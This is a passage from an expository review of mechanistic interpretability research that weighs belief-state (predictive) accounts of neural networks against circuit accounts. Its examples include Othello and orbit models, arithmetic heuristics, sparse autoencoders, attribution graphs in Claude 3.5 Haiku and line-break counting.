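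Training data made a similar difference in Othello. The network that Li and colleagues trained on random games scored at least 0.98 on all three measures, while the one they trained on championship games scored 0.00 for compression and 0.27 for distinction recall. When Vafa and colleagues replaced one move in ten with another legal move, the random-game network still produced a legal game 97 per cent of the time, and the championship network only 5 per cent. Yet a nonlinear probe could read the state of more than 90 per cent of squares from the championship network. The random-game network's success shows that a large collection of local rules can produce very consistent behaviour, at least on the positions tested.

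### Orbits and the inductive-bias probe

Even a network that tracks a state well on its original task may not use it when learning a new one. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, developed a test for this called an inductive-bias probe. Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to favour some patterns over others when its examples fit many. Unlike a linear probe, this test doesn't read activations:

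1. Create a small dataset in which the output depends only on the state. For Othello, this can mean giving each board a random label of 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on this dataset, that is, train it further.
3. Record the copy's predictions $\hat y$ for new inputs.
4. Repeat this with many datasets, then compare the predictions for pairs of inputs $x$ and $x'$.

If the network extrapolates from the state, two inputs with the same state should get the same prediction each time, while inputs with different states should often get different ones. This gives two scores:

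$$\text{respects state} = P\big(\hat y(x) = \hat y(x') \mid \text{same state}\big)$$

$$\text{distinguishes state} = 1 - P\big(\hat y(x) = \hat y(x') \mid \text{different states}\big)$$

For outputs that aren't simply 0 or 1, the researchers compare the network with an "oracle" that receives the true state directly.

They applied this version to a transformer trained on the paths of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. The transformer predicted positions with an R-squared above 0.9999. But when they fine-tuned it on simple functions of the planets' masses, positions and velocities, it often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

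They also fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun and $r$ is the distance between them. The researchers searched for a formula that fitted the network's predictions in each of five samples of solar systems, and found five different formulas, all wrong. One was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions.

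One objection is that a planet's mass barely affects its own path around a much heavier sun, so inferring the mass would do little to help a network predict paths. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two force values from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with masses in the same range, and it did no better.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the failure to how the 2025 study turned positions into tokens. That study divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, whose embeddings started out unrelated. Even after training, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from the embeddings with an R-squared of only 0.86. Without an accurate map of space, a network can hardly compute distances, let alone a force that depends on them.

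Liu and colleagues instead gave transformers continuous coordinates, with some noise added during training to make them more robust. What they could then decode depended on how many past positions the network could see:

| Context length | R-squared for force | R-squared for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

They call the short-context network Newtonian and the long-context one Keplerian, after Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them by a force. The Keplerian network predicted more accurately. The evidence comes only from linear probes, so it does not show that either network uses the decoded quantities. The simulations, which had a single planet and a sun of fixed mass, were also simpler than those of the 2025 study.

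These results weaken the predictive account less than they may seem to. If the sun's mass is known, a planet's position and velocity determine its elliptical orbit and its place on that orbit, and vice versa. Either description is enough to predict the whole path, so the predictive account allows both. Which one a network computes depends on its circuits. Force is useful for explaining orbits and for new tasks, but a network trained only to predict paths does not have to represent it.

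Vafa and colleagues also applied their test to Othello. A transformer trained on the game scored 0.70 for respecting state, no better than one that started the fine-tuning with random weights. For distinguishing state it scored 0.62, while the untrained one scored 0.84. This doesn't contradict the editing experiments, because a network can use the board to choose moves without relying on it to learn a new task. The second score is also hard to interpret because the labels were random, so a network that encodes the board square by square and gives similar boards similar labels would lose points. But that wouldn't explain why training didn't improve the first score. Across several architectures, networks with better scores also learned useful functions of the board more easily, such as which player had more discs.

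### Addition by many heuristics

In arithmetic, the state a network needs at the equals sign is the answer. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how four language models with up to 70 billion parameters complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the final position, where MLPs in the middle and later layers produce the answer. This circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96, and faithfulness stayed high with only about 200 neurons in each of these MLPs.

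Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. For example, one fires on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when it falls within a certain range. No single neuron identifies the answer, but their effects add up. As a simplified example, if some neurons raised the scores of numbers from 150 to 180 and others raised the scores of numbers ending in 8, the highest scores would go to 158, 168 and 178, and further neurons could then favour 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They matched 91 per cent of the most important neurons to at least one type of heuristic, though they had chosen the types by looking at the activations.

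To test this account, they switched off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy fell from about 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts that the heuristic should help with, and by less on other prompts. Switching off neurons from several heuristics that applied to the same prompt reduced accuracy much more. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) notes that removing such neurons leaves many abilities unrelated to arithmetic comparatively intact.

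The model's mistakes also fit this account. On prompts it got wrong, the matching neurons supported the correct answer slightly less on average, though there were no fewer of them. A linear probe could read the correct answer from the later layers, but the researchers fitted and tested it only on prompts the model had answered correctly, so this result does not show that the model reliably computes the answer.

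*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) gives a more orderly account of GPT-J, one of the four models. It finds that the model represents each number as a point on a helix, which records both the number's size and its position on several circles. On a circle with ten steps, for instance, the position gives the last digit, so moving 5 steps on from 7 leads to 2, the last digit of 12. Some MLPs turn the helices for the two numbers into a helix for their sum, and later MLPs use this to produce the answer. Interventions gave evidence that the helix for the sum affects the answer.

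The two accounts may partly describe the same computation. A neuron that fires when the result ends in a certain digit could be reading one of the circles. Nikankin and colleagues regard such periodic features as only part of a more complex mechanism. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) notes that heuristics and exact computation can coexist in one model, and that its methods, including interchange interventions, do not identify a unique algorithm.

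### Testing for an approximate state

A defender of the predictive account can reply that these networks hold an approximate version of the state and may compute it with a set of heuristics. As with blurred belief geometry, this reply is testable only if the defender specifies the approximation in advance.

In a 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues tested the proposal that networks group together boards with the same legal next moves. When they fine-tuned a network to output the board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. In the inductive-bias test, all the networks treated two different boards more alike if they had the same legal moves. However, such boards may also have more discs in common, so a stricter test would compare pairs that differ on the same number of squares.

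A more general test could start from the cost of confusing two states. Suppose that two contexts occur with relative frequencies $w_1$ and $w_2$, which add up to one, and lead to next-token distributions $p_1$ and $p_2$. A predictor that treats them alike can do no better than the average distribution $\bar p = w_1p_1 + w_2p_2$. Its extra loss is then

$$w_1\, D(p_1 \,\|\, \bar p) + w_2\, D(p_2 \,\|\, \bar p)$$

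where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the source with hidden states X and Y, for example, the chance of a 1 is zero immediately after a 1 and one quarter after a single 0. Confusing these contexts costs about 0.14 bits each time. Confusing a run of 20 zeros with a run of 21 costs less than a millionth of a bit, and such long runs are rare. A small network should therefore learn the first distinction long before the second, if it learns the second at all. For distinctions that matter only later, the same calculation can use longer continuations.

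Researchers could rank the distinctions in this way before training networks of different sizes. They could then swap activations between contexts that a network supposedly merges, and check that its predictions stay the same for several tokens. If a network merged two contexts whose distinction matters more for prediction, while separating two whose distinction matters less, that would count against the reply. Defenders of the reply might answer that the more important distinction was harder to compute, but they would then need an independent measure of difficulty.

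The reply explains some of the street-map results better than others. A network trained on shortest routes never encounters a wrong turn in training, so training doesn't penalize it for handling one badly, and we would expect it to fail on detours. Compression failures are harder to explain, because these networks treated histories that led to the same place differently, whereas a coarser state merges too many histories. Explaining these failures would require predicting when a limited network introduces distinctions that don't exist. One clue is that the shortest-route network made more of these errors at intersections with more two-way streets.

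## Evidence from language models trained on ordinary text

Researchers studying Othello, a street map or an artificial source can calculate the correct state after any sequence and then look for it in the network. They can't do this for ordinary text, because its hidden states are unknown. To find belief states in a large language model, they must either search the activations for shapes that look like belief geometry or use text in which they control at least one hidden variable. A circuit account doesn't require knowledge of the source, but large models have too many parts to examine one by one, and most parts do several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders help with both problems.

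### Sparse autoencoders

Single neurons are poor units of explanation because most respond to a mixture of unrelated things. One likely reason is that a model must represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, *Circuit Tracing*, 2025). Researchers call this superposition.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo the mixing. It rewrites an activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

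$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W h + b) \qquad\qquad \hat h = c + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Each direction $d_i$ is called a feature, and $f_i$ is how strongly it is active. Training adjusts $W$, $b$, $c$ and the directions to make $\hat h$ close to $h$, with a penalty for having many active features. Google DeepMind's autoencoder for one layer of the language model Gemma-2-9B has 16,384 features, of which about 68 are active on an average token. Researchers label each feature by looking at the text that activates it.

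This works best if activations really are sums of a few nearly perpendicular directions that come and go independently. Belief states are different. In a belief triangle, the directions from the centre to the three corners are 120 degrees apart and add up to zero. The belief (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) lies at $0.5\,v_A + 0.3\,v_B + 0.2\,v_C$, but subtracting 0.2 from all three coefficients gives the same point:

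$$0.5\,v_A + 0.3\,v_B + 0.2\,v_C = 0.3\,v_A + 0.1\,v_B$$

The penalty favours the shorter description, so the autoencoder would show state C as absent although it has a probability of 0.2. With a larger dictionary, it could also give separate features to different regions of the triangle, which researchers call tiling. The features then show roughly where the belief lies, but none corresponds to a hidden state, and the dictionary doesn't show that they belong together.

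### A search for belief geometry in Gemma-2-9B

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to reassemble such pieces. The search had three steps:

1. Group features whose directions lie close to a shared low-dimensional subspace.
2. Take the part of the residual stream that each group contributes, and fit simplices with two to seven corners to it.
3. Keep the groups that a simplex with at least three corners fits well.

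Levinson excluded simplices with two corners because they are lines, which look the same as ordinary features. In a small transformer trained on five parallel artificial sources, the method found a separate group for each source, although the R-squared with the true beliefs ranged from 0.31 to 0.89. In Gemma-2-9B, the method produced 13 candidates.

A group of features can form a triangle without encoding a mixture of states, since features that tile some aspect of the context can also form a triangle. Levinson therefore tested whether position in the simplex predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than the best single feature in the group did. He ran the test on 50 tokens whose probabilities varied a lot, separately for positions near the corners and positions in the interior. As a control, he divided the features into random groups, three of which passed the geometric screening.

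Five of the 13 candidates passed on at least one kind of position. The middle columns give the share of the 50 tokens for which the position in the simplex was the better predictor:

| Group | Near corners | Interior | Steering score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512_181 | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |
| 512_229 | 1.00 | 0.58 | not tested |
| 512_471 | 0.00 | 0.84 | not tested |
| 512_504 | 0.00 | 1.00 | not tested |
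| 768_596 | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.419 |
| Three random groups | 0.00 to 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.150 to 0.358 |

Three random groups are too few to support Levinson's central result, that five real groups passed the test and no random ones did. If the five passes had been distributed by chance among all 16 groups, all three random groups would have failed about 29 per cent of the time. The test also favours the simplex, because a position in a triangle consists of two numbers and a single feature supplies only one. Any two useful features might outperform a single feature for the same reason, so it would be fairer to compare the simplex with the best pair of features.

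For the steering score, Levinson pushed the model's activations towards a corner and had another language model judge whether the resulting text matched that corner's description. Four of the five groups did not qualify because the judge could not reliably recognise their corners even in ordinary text. Seven of the eight candidates that qualified scored lower than the best random group.

The exception was 768_596, whose corners seem to stand for the third, first and second person, but the judge could almost never recognise the second-person corner, and steering worked mainly between the other two. Inside the triangle, position was a worse predictor than the best single feature. The evidence for this group therefore concerns one edge of the triangle, which is a line, the kind of structure Levinson had excluded at the start. Levinson calls the findings preliminary and argues that confirming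 them would require text with verifiable labels for the hidden states.

### A hidden variable planted in generated text

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* gets such labels by adding a hidden variable to the text. The language model Gemma-2-2B generated 400,000 short documents while the researcher steered it along one of eight unrelated sparse-autoencoder directions at a time. The directions were arranged in a ring, and at each token the active direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise changed to one of its two neighbours. The researcher then trained a transformer with 110 million parameters from scratch on the documents, without giving it any information about the steering.

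In this setup one can calculate the ideal belief about the active direction, even though nobody knows the other hidden causes of the text. The steered model itself supplies the missing probabilities:

$$T^{(x)}_{ij} = T_{ij}\; p_j(x \mid \text{text so far})$$

Here $T_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from direction $i$ to direction $j$, and $p_j$ is the probability that the writing model gives to token $x$ when steered along $j$. Even this ideal reader, which applies the usual update rule to these quantities, identifies the active direction only 76.2 per cent of the time. Singling out one of eight equally likely directions takes about 2.1 nats of evidence, and each token provides about 0.05 to 0.1 nats. A reader that starts with all eight equally likely would therefore need 20 to 40 tokens, but a direction lasts only 20 tokens on average.

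The researcher also trained a control network on text in which the active direction could jump to any of the other seven. Linear probes on the same ring-structured documents gave these results:

| Reader | R-squared with the ideal belief | Correct direction |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on the ring | 0.49 | 0.577 |
| Network trained on random jumps | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Ideal reader | 1 | 0.762 |

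The control network had learned to recognise the eight directions but had no ring to learn. Its high score shows that most of the probe's success comes from detecting which direction currently influences the text. Only the remaining difference of 0.08 can come from knowing which directions follow which, and a belief update needs that knowledge. This reading is supported by the two networks' equal scores before the first change of direction in a document, where knowing the ring doesn't help even an ideal reader.

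The network's representations of the directions themselves also partly reflected the ring. The researcher averaged the activations for each direction, using only tokens before the first change so that earlier directions could not affect the averages, and then fitted a circle through the eight averages. Of the 2,520 possible orders of eight points on a ring, the true order fitted best. However, the circle accounted for only 38 per cent of the variation between the averages. In the control networks, the true order did not fit unusually well. The study includes no interventions, so it does not show whether the network's predictions depend on either the belief or the ring.

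### Curved representations of a distribution

Researchers can also control only the prompt, leaving the model and its training text unchanged. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The model has a single token for each number from 0 to 999, so its next-token probabilities directly show its predicted distribution for the next number. After about 100 numbers, the predicted distribution closely matched the true one.

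When the researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700, the activations moved along a smooth curve, and varying the standard deviation produced a second curve. Linear probes distinguished nine means with up to 99 per cent accuracy. But a probe trained to separate 300 from 350 got worse at separating neighbouring means further along the curve, so no single direction represented "a higher mean". The researchers also could not reconstruct the activations for other combinations of mean and standard deviation by adding movements along the two curves, whereas transformers learned factored representations for independent artificial sources.

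Sarfati and colleagues then tried to change the model's expected mean from 300 to 500. Moving the activations in a straight line towards those for 700 raised the mean but also made the predicted distribution much wider. Moving them along the curve kept the width close to 100. They conclude that straight-line steering takes activations away from the values that represent normal distributions, and that researchers should map the curve before intervening.

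The theory of belief states suggests another interpretation of the wider distribution. In a simplex, the point halfway between two certainties means that both are equally likely. Someone who thought that the numbers came either from a source with mean 300 or from one with mean 700, each with a standard deviation of 100, would predict a distribution with two peaks and a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{100^2 + 200^2} \approx 224$$

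Averaging the *logarithms* of the two distributions and rescaling would instead give a single normal distribution with mean 500 and standard deviation 100. The widening the researchers saw is closer to the first case. If the steered output has two peaks, the straight line may pass through a valid belief other than the one they wanted. A single broad peak would favour their explanation.

They also changed the mean abruptly from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. The model's predicted mean soon reached the new value, while its predicted standard deviation rose at first and took about 300 tokens to settle. An ideal Bayesian reader who assumed that all the numbers came from one unchanging normal distribution would adapt far more slowly. After 300 new numbers, it would still estimate a mean of about 392 and a standard deviation of about 196.

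Sarfati and colleagues say that the model therefore does not behave like this ideal reader. But a reader who expected occasional changes would also adapt quickly, and when the researchers alternated between two distributions several times, the model adapted faster after each change. One can't say which prior an ideal reader should have without knowing what kinds of number lists occur in the training text, so a mismatch with one ideal reader is weak evidence against the predictive account. Researchers could choose another ideal reader afterwards that matches the model, but that would also be only weak support for the account.

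### Attribution graphs

On the circuit side, the most ambitious attempt to trace how a large model computes its answers came from the AI company Anthropic in March 2025. Ameisen and colleagues introduced attribution graphs, which show the intermediate steps behind one output on one prompt. They begin with a replacement model, in which a cross-layer transcoder takes over the work of the MLPs. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict what the MLPs will output instead of copying its own input. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, then

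$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\, x^{\ell}\big) \qquad\qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W^{k\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}\, a^{k}$$

where $a^{\ell}$ holds the feature activations, $\hat y^{\ell}$ is the predicted MLP output, and JumpReLU sets activations below a threshold to zero. Each feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

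In an 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. These were prompts on which the original was right but less than 80 per cent confident. To study a particular prompt, the researchers add correction terms and copy the attention patterns and normalisation factors from the original run, so that the outputs match exactly. The input to any feature $t$, before its threshold, is then a plain sum over earlier nodes $s$:

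$$\text{input}(t) = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

Each term is one arrow in the graph. A short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers remove the least influential nodes. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20 per cent of the explained behaviour. Finally, they group features with similar meanings by hand.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. In one example, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". Another path leads from Dallas to Austin without passing through Texas.

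The researchers tested the two-step path in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model output other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, it output "Sacramento". This replacement works like an interchange intervention in which the state is the variable.

Another case bears more directly on the predictive account. The model was given the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Changing them there altered the last word, while the same change at other positions had no effect. The researchers then inserted features for a chosen word in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with that word in 70 per cent of cases. So the model carried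 information about a word several tokens ahead, as a good predictor of whole futures should. The experiments do not show whether the strength of each feature matches the probability of the word.

The method also showed that a model can use the same mechanism in very different kinds of text. A feature that helps add numbers ending in 6 and 9 was active in a journal citation, where the model had to predict the year of volume 36. The model apparently reached the answer, 1995, by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. Swapping in a feature for adding numbers ending in 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

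Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even in these the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. When the model wrote poems, they found features for planned words about half the time, either because the model does not always plan or because the transcoder failed to capture them.

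Ameisen and colleagues describe several reasons for failure:

- **Attention.** The graphs copy the attention patterns without explaining them. In the "Aunt Sally" example, the graph links the first "Sally" to the prediction but leaves out the matching "Aunt" that made an induction head look there.
- **Missing features.** Even with 30 million features, the transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a reconstruction error of about 22 per cent. On a disguised request for malware, almost all the nodes at the disguised words were unexplained error terms.
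- **Inactive features.** A model may give an answer because something suppressed a competing feature, but by default the graphs show only active features.
- **Different mechanisms.** The replacement can reach the right output in another way. One layer after an intervention, its response pointed in roughly the same direction as the original's, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over later layers.

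The last problem arises partly because a feature can write to many layers at once. When Ameisen and colleagues used a separate transcoder for each layer on an analogy about Copenhagen and Denmark, they saw a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version reduced this path to features in the first layer. That makes the graph easier to read, but it hides how Copenhagen and Denmark features may strengthen each other across layers. Experiments on the original model are therefore essential, and other groups can now run them too. According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such features, several groups have rebuilt the method for open models, including versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen.

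### A character's belief

Each attribution graph covers a single prompt, but other researchers study one ability across many prompts, such as how a model distinguishes what a character thinks from what is true. "Belief" in this research means a character's belief, such as Anna's opinion that a cup is blue, rather than the model's belief state. Anna's opinion can still be one of the hidden causes that the model's belief state covers. After reading that Anna thinks the cup is blue when it is really red, an ideal predictor is nearly certain of both her opinion and the cup's actual color.

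Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied this in models from the Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used distributed alignment search to find which subspaces to swap between prompts. A subspace that controlled answers about what Anna thinks also controlled answers about reality, 87 to 95 per cent as effectively, and vice versa. The believed colour and the real colour therefore seem to use the same kind of storage, which they call a value slot.

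Researchers found the distinction between belief and reality at the last token of the question. There they inserted a small part of the activations, the belief subspace, from a sentence about someone's belief about a different object of a different colour. In every test, the model switched from giving the cup's real colour to the colour Anna believed it to be, and it never gave the other sentence's colour. The insertion therefore changed which of the two stored colours the model used, without supplying a new one. A separate subspace switched answers from belief to reality. Removing the belief subspace from an otherwise normal run of OLMo-2-7B reduced correct answers about belief from 96 per cent to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size had almost no effect.

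The study gives an example of why probes are not enough. In one Qwen model, a linear probe on the colour word perfectly distinguished the colour in Anna's belief from the colour in reality. But swapping the value slot at that word affected answers about belief and answers about reality alike. The distinction was present at that word, but the swap did not control it, so a researcher relying on the probe would have looked for the mechanism in the wrong place.

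A model sometimes has to infer a character's belief from what the character saw. When Steele and colleagues changed which of two painters a character had watched, the model's answer changed in about 99 per cent of cases. They did not find the components responsible, but they build on *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), which proposes a mechanism. In this proposal, the model creates an internal tag for the sentence about who saw whom, keeps one copy at that sentence and moves another to later tokens. Attention then matches the two copies and retrieves information about the observed character, much as an induction head matches two copies of a word.

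This circuit account is still incomplete because it identifies subspaces and positions but not all the attention heads and MLPs that write to and read from them. The sentences also came from only a few short templates. One secondary control failed on the Qwen models, and Steele and colleagues attribute this to slightly unusual activations in the sentences they copied from.

### Counting characters before a line break

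*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published in October 2025) describes a curved representation and the attention heads that operate on it. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in text wrapped to a fixed width, as in old emails or source code. The model receives tokens rather than a page, so it has to track how many characters each line contains.

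In one example, the line width is 50 characters and the current line has reached 42. If the next word is "tin", it fits, because the space and the word bring the line to 46. If the next word is "aluminum", the line would reach 51, so the model should start a new line.

When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150 characters, the averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions held 95 per cent of their variation. The model therefore does not store the count along a single direction, even though a linear probe could read the current count from an early layer with an R-squared of 0.985. Ten sparse features covered the curve in overlapping ranges. For instance, one was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. Usually two were active at once, and their relative strength showed where the count lay between them.

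To check that the model uses the curve, the researchers replaced the average activation for the true count with the average for another count. Making this swap in only the six dimensions changed where the model broke the line. Removing those dimensions harmed predictions mainly where a line break was due.

Other models have similar curves, although not all of them do the task well. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) found that Gemma-2-9B predicted 78 per cent of line breaks correctly. The largest GPT-2 model predicted 20 per cent, compared with 64 per cent for the much smaller Pythia-410m. T-Tech attributes such differences to training data more than size. The paper's evidence about the representations comes from probes and averages, without interventions.

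The attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku use the curve to work out how many characters remain. The model represents the line width on a similar curve, and a head's query-key part rotates one curve relative to the other. A circle gives a simplified picture. Suppose that each character corresponds to an angle $k$, that the count is $c$ and the width is $w$, and that the head rotates one of them by $\varphi$. The attention score is then proportional to

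$$\cos\big(k\,(w - c) - \varphi\big)$$

which is highest when $w - c = \varphi/k$. With 2 degrees per character and a rotation of 20 degrees, the head responds most strongly when 10 characters remain. But it would hardly distinguish 10 from 20, because the cosine of 20 degrees is still 0.94. The twists of the real curve through further dimensions make nearby counts easier to tell apart, and several heads with different offsets together give a more precise estimate.

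Later the model represents the number of remaining characters and the length of the likely next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces. The word fits if its length is no greater than the number of remaining characters. Because the two numbers lie on separate axes, a single flat boundary separates the cases in which the word fits from those in which it doesn't.

Many attention heads each contribute part of the curve's shape, because no single head's output varies enough to produce the whole. Gurnee and colleagues also found character sequences that disrupt these heads and cause errors in the model's estimate of its position in the line, an effect they compare to visual illusions.

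The researchers first found this computation with an attribution graph, which describes it as many interactions between sparse features. They call the extra detail a "complexity tax", since the rotation of one curve can replace all those interactions. But they could give the geometric description only because they knew which quantity to look for. For a hidden variable that nobody has thought of, sparse features may still be the only starting point.

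The task also involves belief, because the text so far fixes the character count but the reader has to infer the line width. Each line break shows that the last word fitted and the next one did not. Gurnee and colleagues use the opening of the Gettysburg Address, wrapped at 40 characters, as an example. The first line has 34 characters, and the next word would have brought it to 42, so the width is between 34 and 41. The second line has 40 characters, so the width must be 40 or 41.

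Claude 3.5 Haiku usually predicts line breaks correctly by the third line, but the researchers did not determine how close its inference is to optimal. One could calculate an ideal reader's belief about the line width after each line and compare it with the model's position on the width curve. Because an ideal reader is still unsure of the width after one line, the comparison would also show whether the model represents that uncertainty or only a single estimate.

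## Whether the two kinds of explanation compete

Gurnee and colleagues described the line-break computation twice, once as many interactions between sparse features and once as the rotation of a single curve. Both descriptions fitted the same attention heads, so they did not have to choose one. Predictive and circuit accounts are harder to compare because they often answer different questions, and each side can argue that the other's answer is not an explanation.

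### Marr's three levels

In his 1982 book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr proposed describing any information-processing system at three levels. The computational level covers what the system computes and why. The level of representation and algorithm covers how it encodes its inputs and outputs, and the steps that turn inputs into outputs. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. Marr's example was a cash register, which adds because addition suits the way we pay for goods. It may encode numbers in decimal or binary, and it may run on gears or transistors.

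The belief state of an ideal reader belongs to the computational level, because it follows from the data source and Bayes' rule whether or not anyone trains a network. But the claim that a network's activations contain the belief geometry is about representation. A network could make the same predictions with another encoding, as Goldstein's hand-set transformer did for the Random-Random-XOR process. The term "predictive account" therefore covers claims at two levels, and evidence for one kind of claim is not automatically evidence for the other.

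A circuit account covers the algorithm and its implementation, since it assigns each step to a named component. (Attention heads are themselves software running on chips, so "hardware" is relative here.) For the one-layer Mess3 network, researchers have something to say at every level:

| Level | The one-layer Mess3 network |
|---|---|
| What it computes, and why | The belief about the current state, because this gives the lowest loss |
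| Representation and algorithm | Points in a triangle; add up decaying shifts, then correct the sum |
| Implementation | An attention head does the adding and the MLP does the correcting |

Knowledge at one level can narrow the options at another. In that network, the sign of an eigenvalue of the data source determined whether one attention head was enough.

### An argument against predictive accounts

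1. To explain a behaviour is to say how it would change if the parts that produce it changed.
2. Belief states do not mention parts.
3. So belief states describe a network's behaviour without explaining it.

The opening premise conflates two ideas from philosophy. James Woodward holds that an explanation shows how an outcome would have differed if something else had been different. Carl Craver and other philosophers of mechanism require the things that differ to be parts of a mechanism. If we accept only Woodward's idea, the argument fails, because one can also intervene on the training data. For example, without looking inside either network, we can infer from the predictive account that a network trained on a bag of 29 coins will have a higher loss on the fair coin after four flips than one trained on a bag of three.

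A critic could object that this explains how the network came to behave as it does, not what it is doing now, but researchers can also intervene on the finished network. In the networks that infer a hidden common cause, adding a measured amount of belief along one direction in the residual stream changed several predictions together, much as Bayes' rule requires. An encoded belief has a location in the network, so the premise that belief states do not mention parts holds only for the ideal reader's belief. Even if a direction does not count as a "part", it supports the same kind of what-if claim as an attention head does.

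The argument still partly applies to predictive accounts that rest on a probe alone. Even when the claim that a network encodes a belief has been well tested, researchers cannot predict from it alone the effect of removing a particular attention head, because other heads might or might not supply the same information.

### An argument against circuit accounts

1. Networks with different architectures behave alike when they are trained on the same data.
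2. Their circuits differ.
3. What differs between networks cannot explain what they have in common.
4. So circuits do not explain the behaviour that the networks share.

The transformer and the GRU that Riechers and colleagues trained on "Dursley" and "Wonka" fit this description well, since only the transformer has attention heads.

However, networks that agree on their training data may behave differently on other inputs. Shai described a way to test this to Filan. One trains a network on texts that each come from one of two sources, which have the same hidden structure but different vocabularies, and then tests it on texts that mix the vocabularies. To illustrate, suppose one source is the Zero-One-Random process and the other is a copy that emits *a* for 0 and *b* for 1. A network that had learned the common structure would treat "0, *b*" like "0, 1" and expect a coin flip next. A network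 that had learned the two sources separately could predict every training text just as well, but would have no sensible continuation here. Bayes' rule gives no prediction either, because neither source can produce *b* after 0, so the belief update would divide by zero. One has to look inside a network to know what it will do with these mixed texts.

Whether the circuits differ depends on how finely one describes them. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite work in which the algorithm stayed fairly constant across training, tasks and model sizes while the components implementing it changed. A GRU, unlike a transformer, has no attention heads, but both might store the first name and recall it later.

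It is also doubtful that circuits fail to explain behaviour just because they differ between networks. Two calculators with different wiring both give 12 for 7 + 5. Arithmetic explains why they agree only if we assume that each adds correctly, and we need the wiring to explain why each does. The argument does show that a circuit found in one network cannot by itself explain why other networks behave the same way, but circuit researchers don't have to claim that it can.

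The two accounts usually do not compete, but they do when they imply different results for the same experiment. For some positions in Othello, for example, an explanation based on the true board implies different results from one based on local rules.

### Many explanations of one small network

Both arguments assume that there is only one circuit to find. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed the exclusive-or of two bits, which is 1 if exactly one of the bits is 1.

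They first looked for circuits and then interpreted them. They tested every subnetwork with everything else deleted, and 85 of them computed exclusive-or perfectly. For each of these circuits, they looked for consistent ways to read every neuron as a logic gate. They found 536 per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total.

It is easy to see how one neuron can have two readings. Suppose that its activation is the sum of the two input bits:

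| Inputs | Activation | Cut between 0 and 1 | Cut between 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

With the lower cut the neuron computes "or", and with the higher cut it computes "and". Nothing about the neuron alone favours either reading.

Méloux and colleagues then worked in the other direction. They started from two candidate algorithms and used interchange interventions to test where in the network each might run. Both algorithms passed perfectly, in 159 placements.

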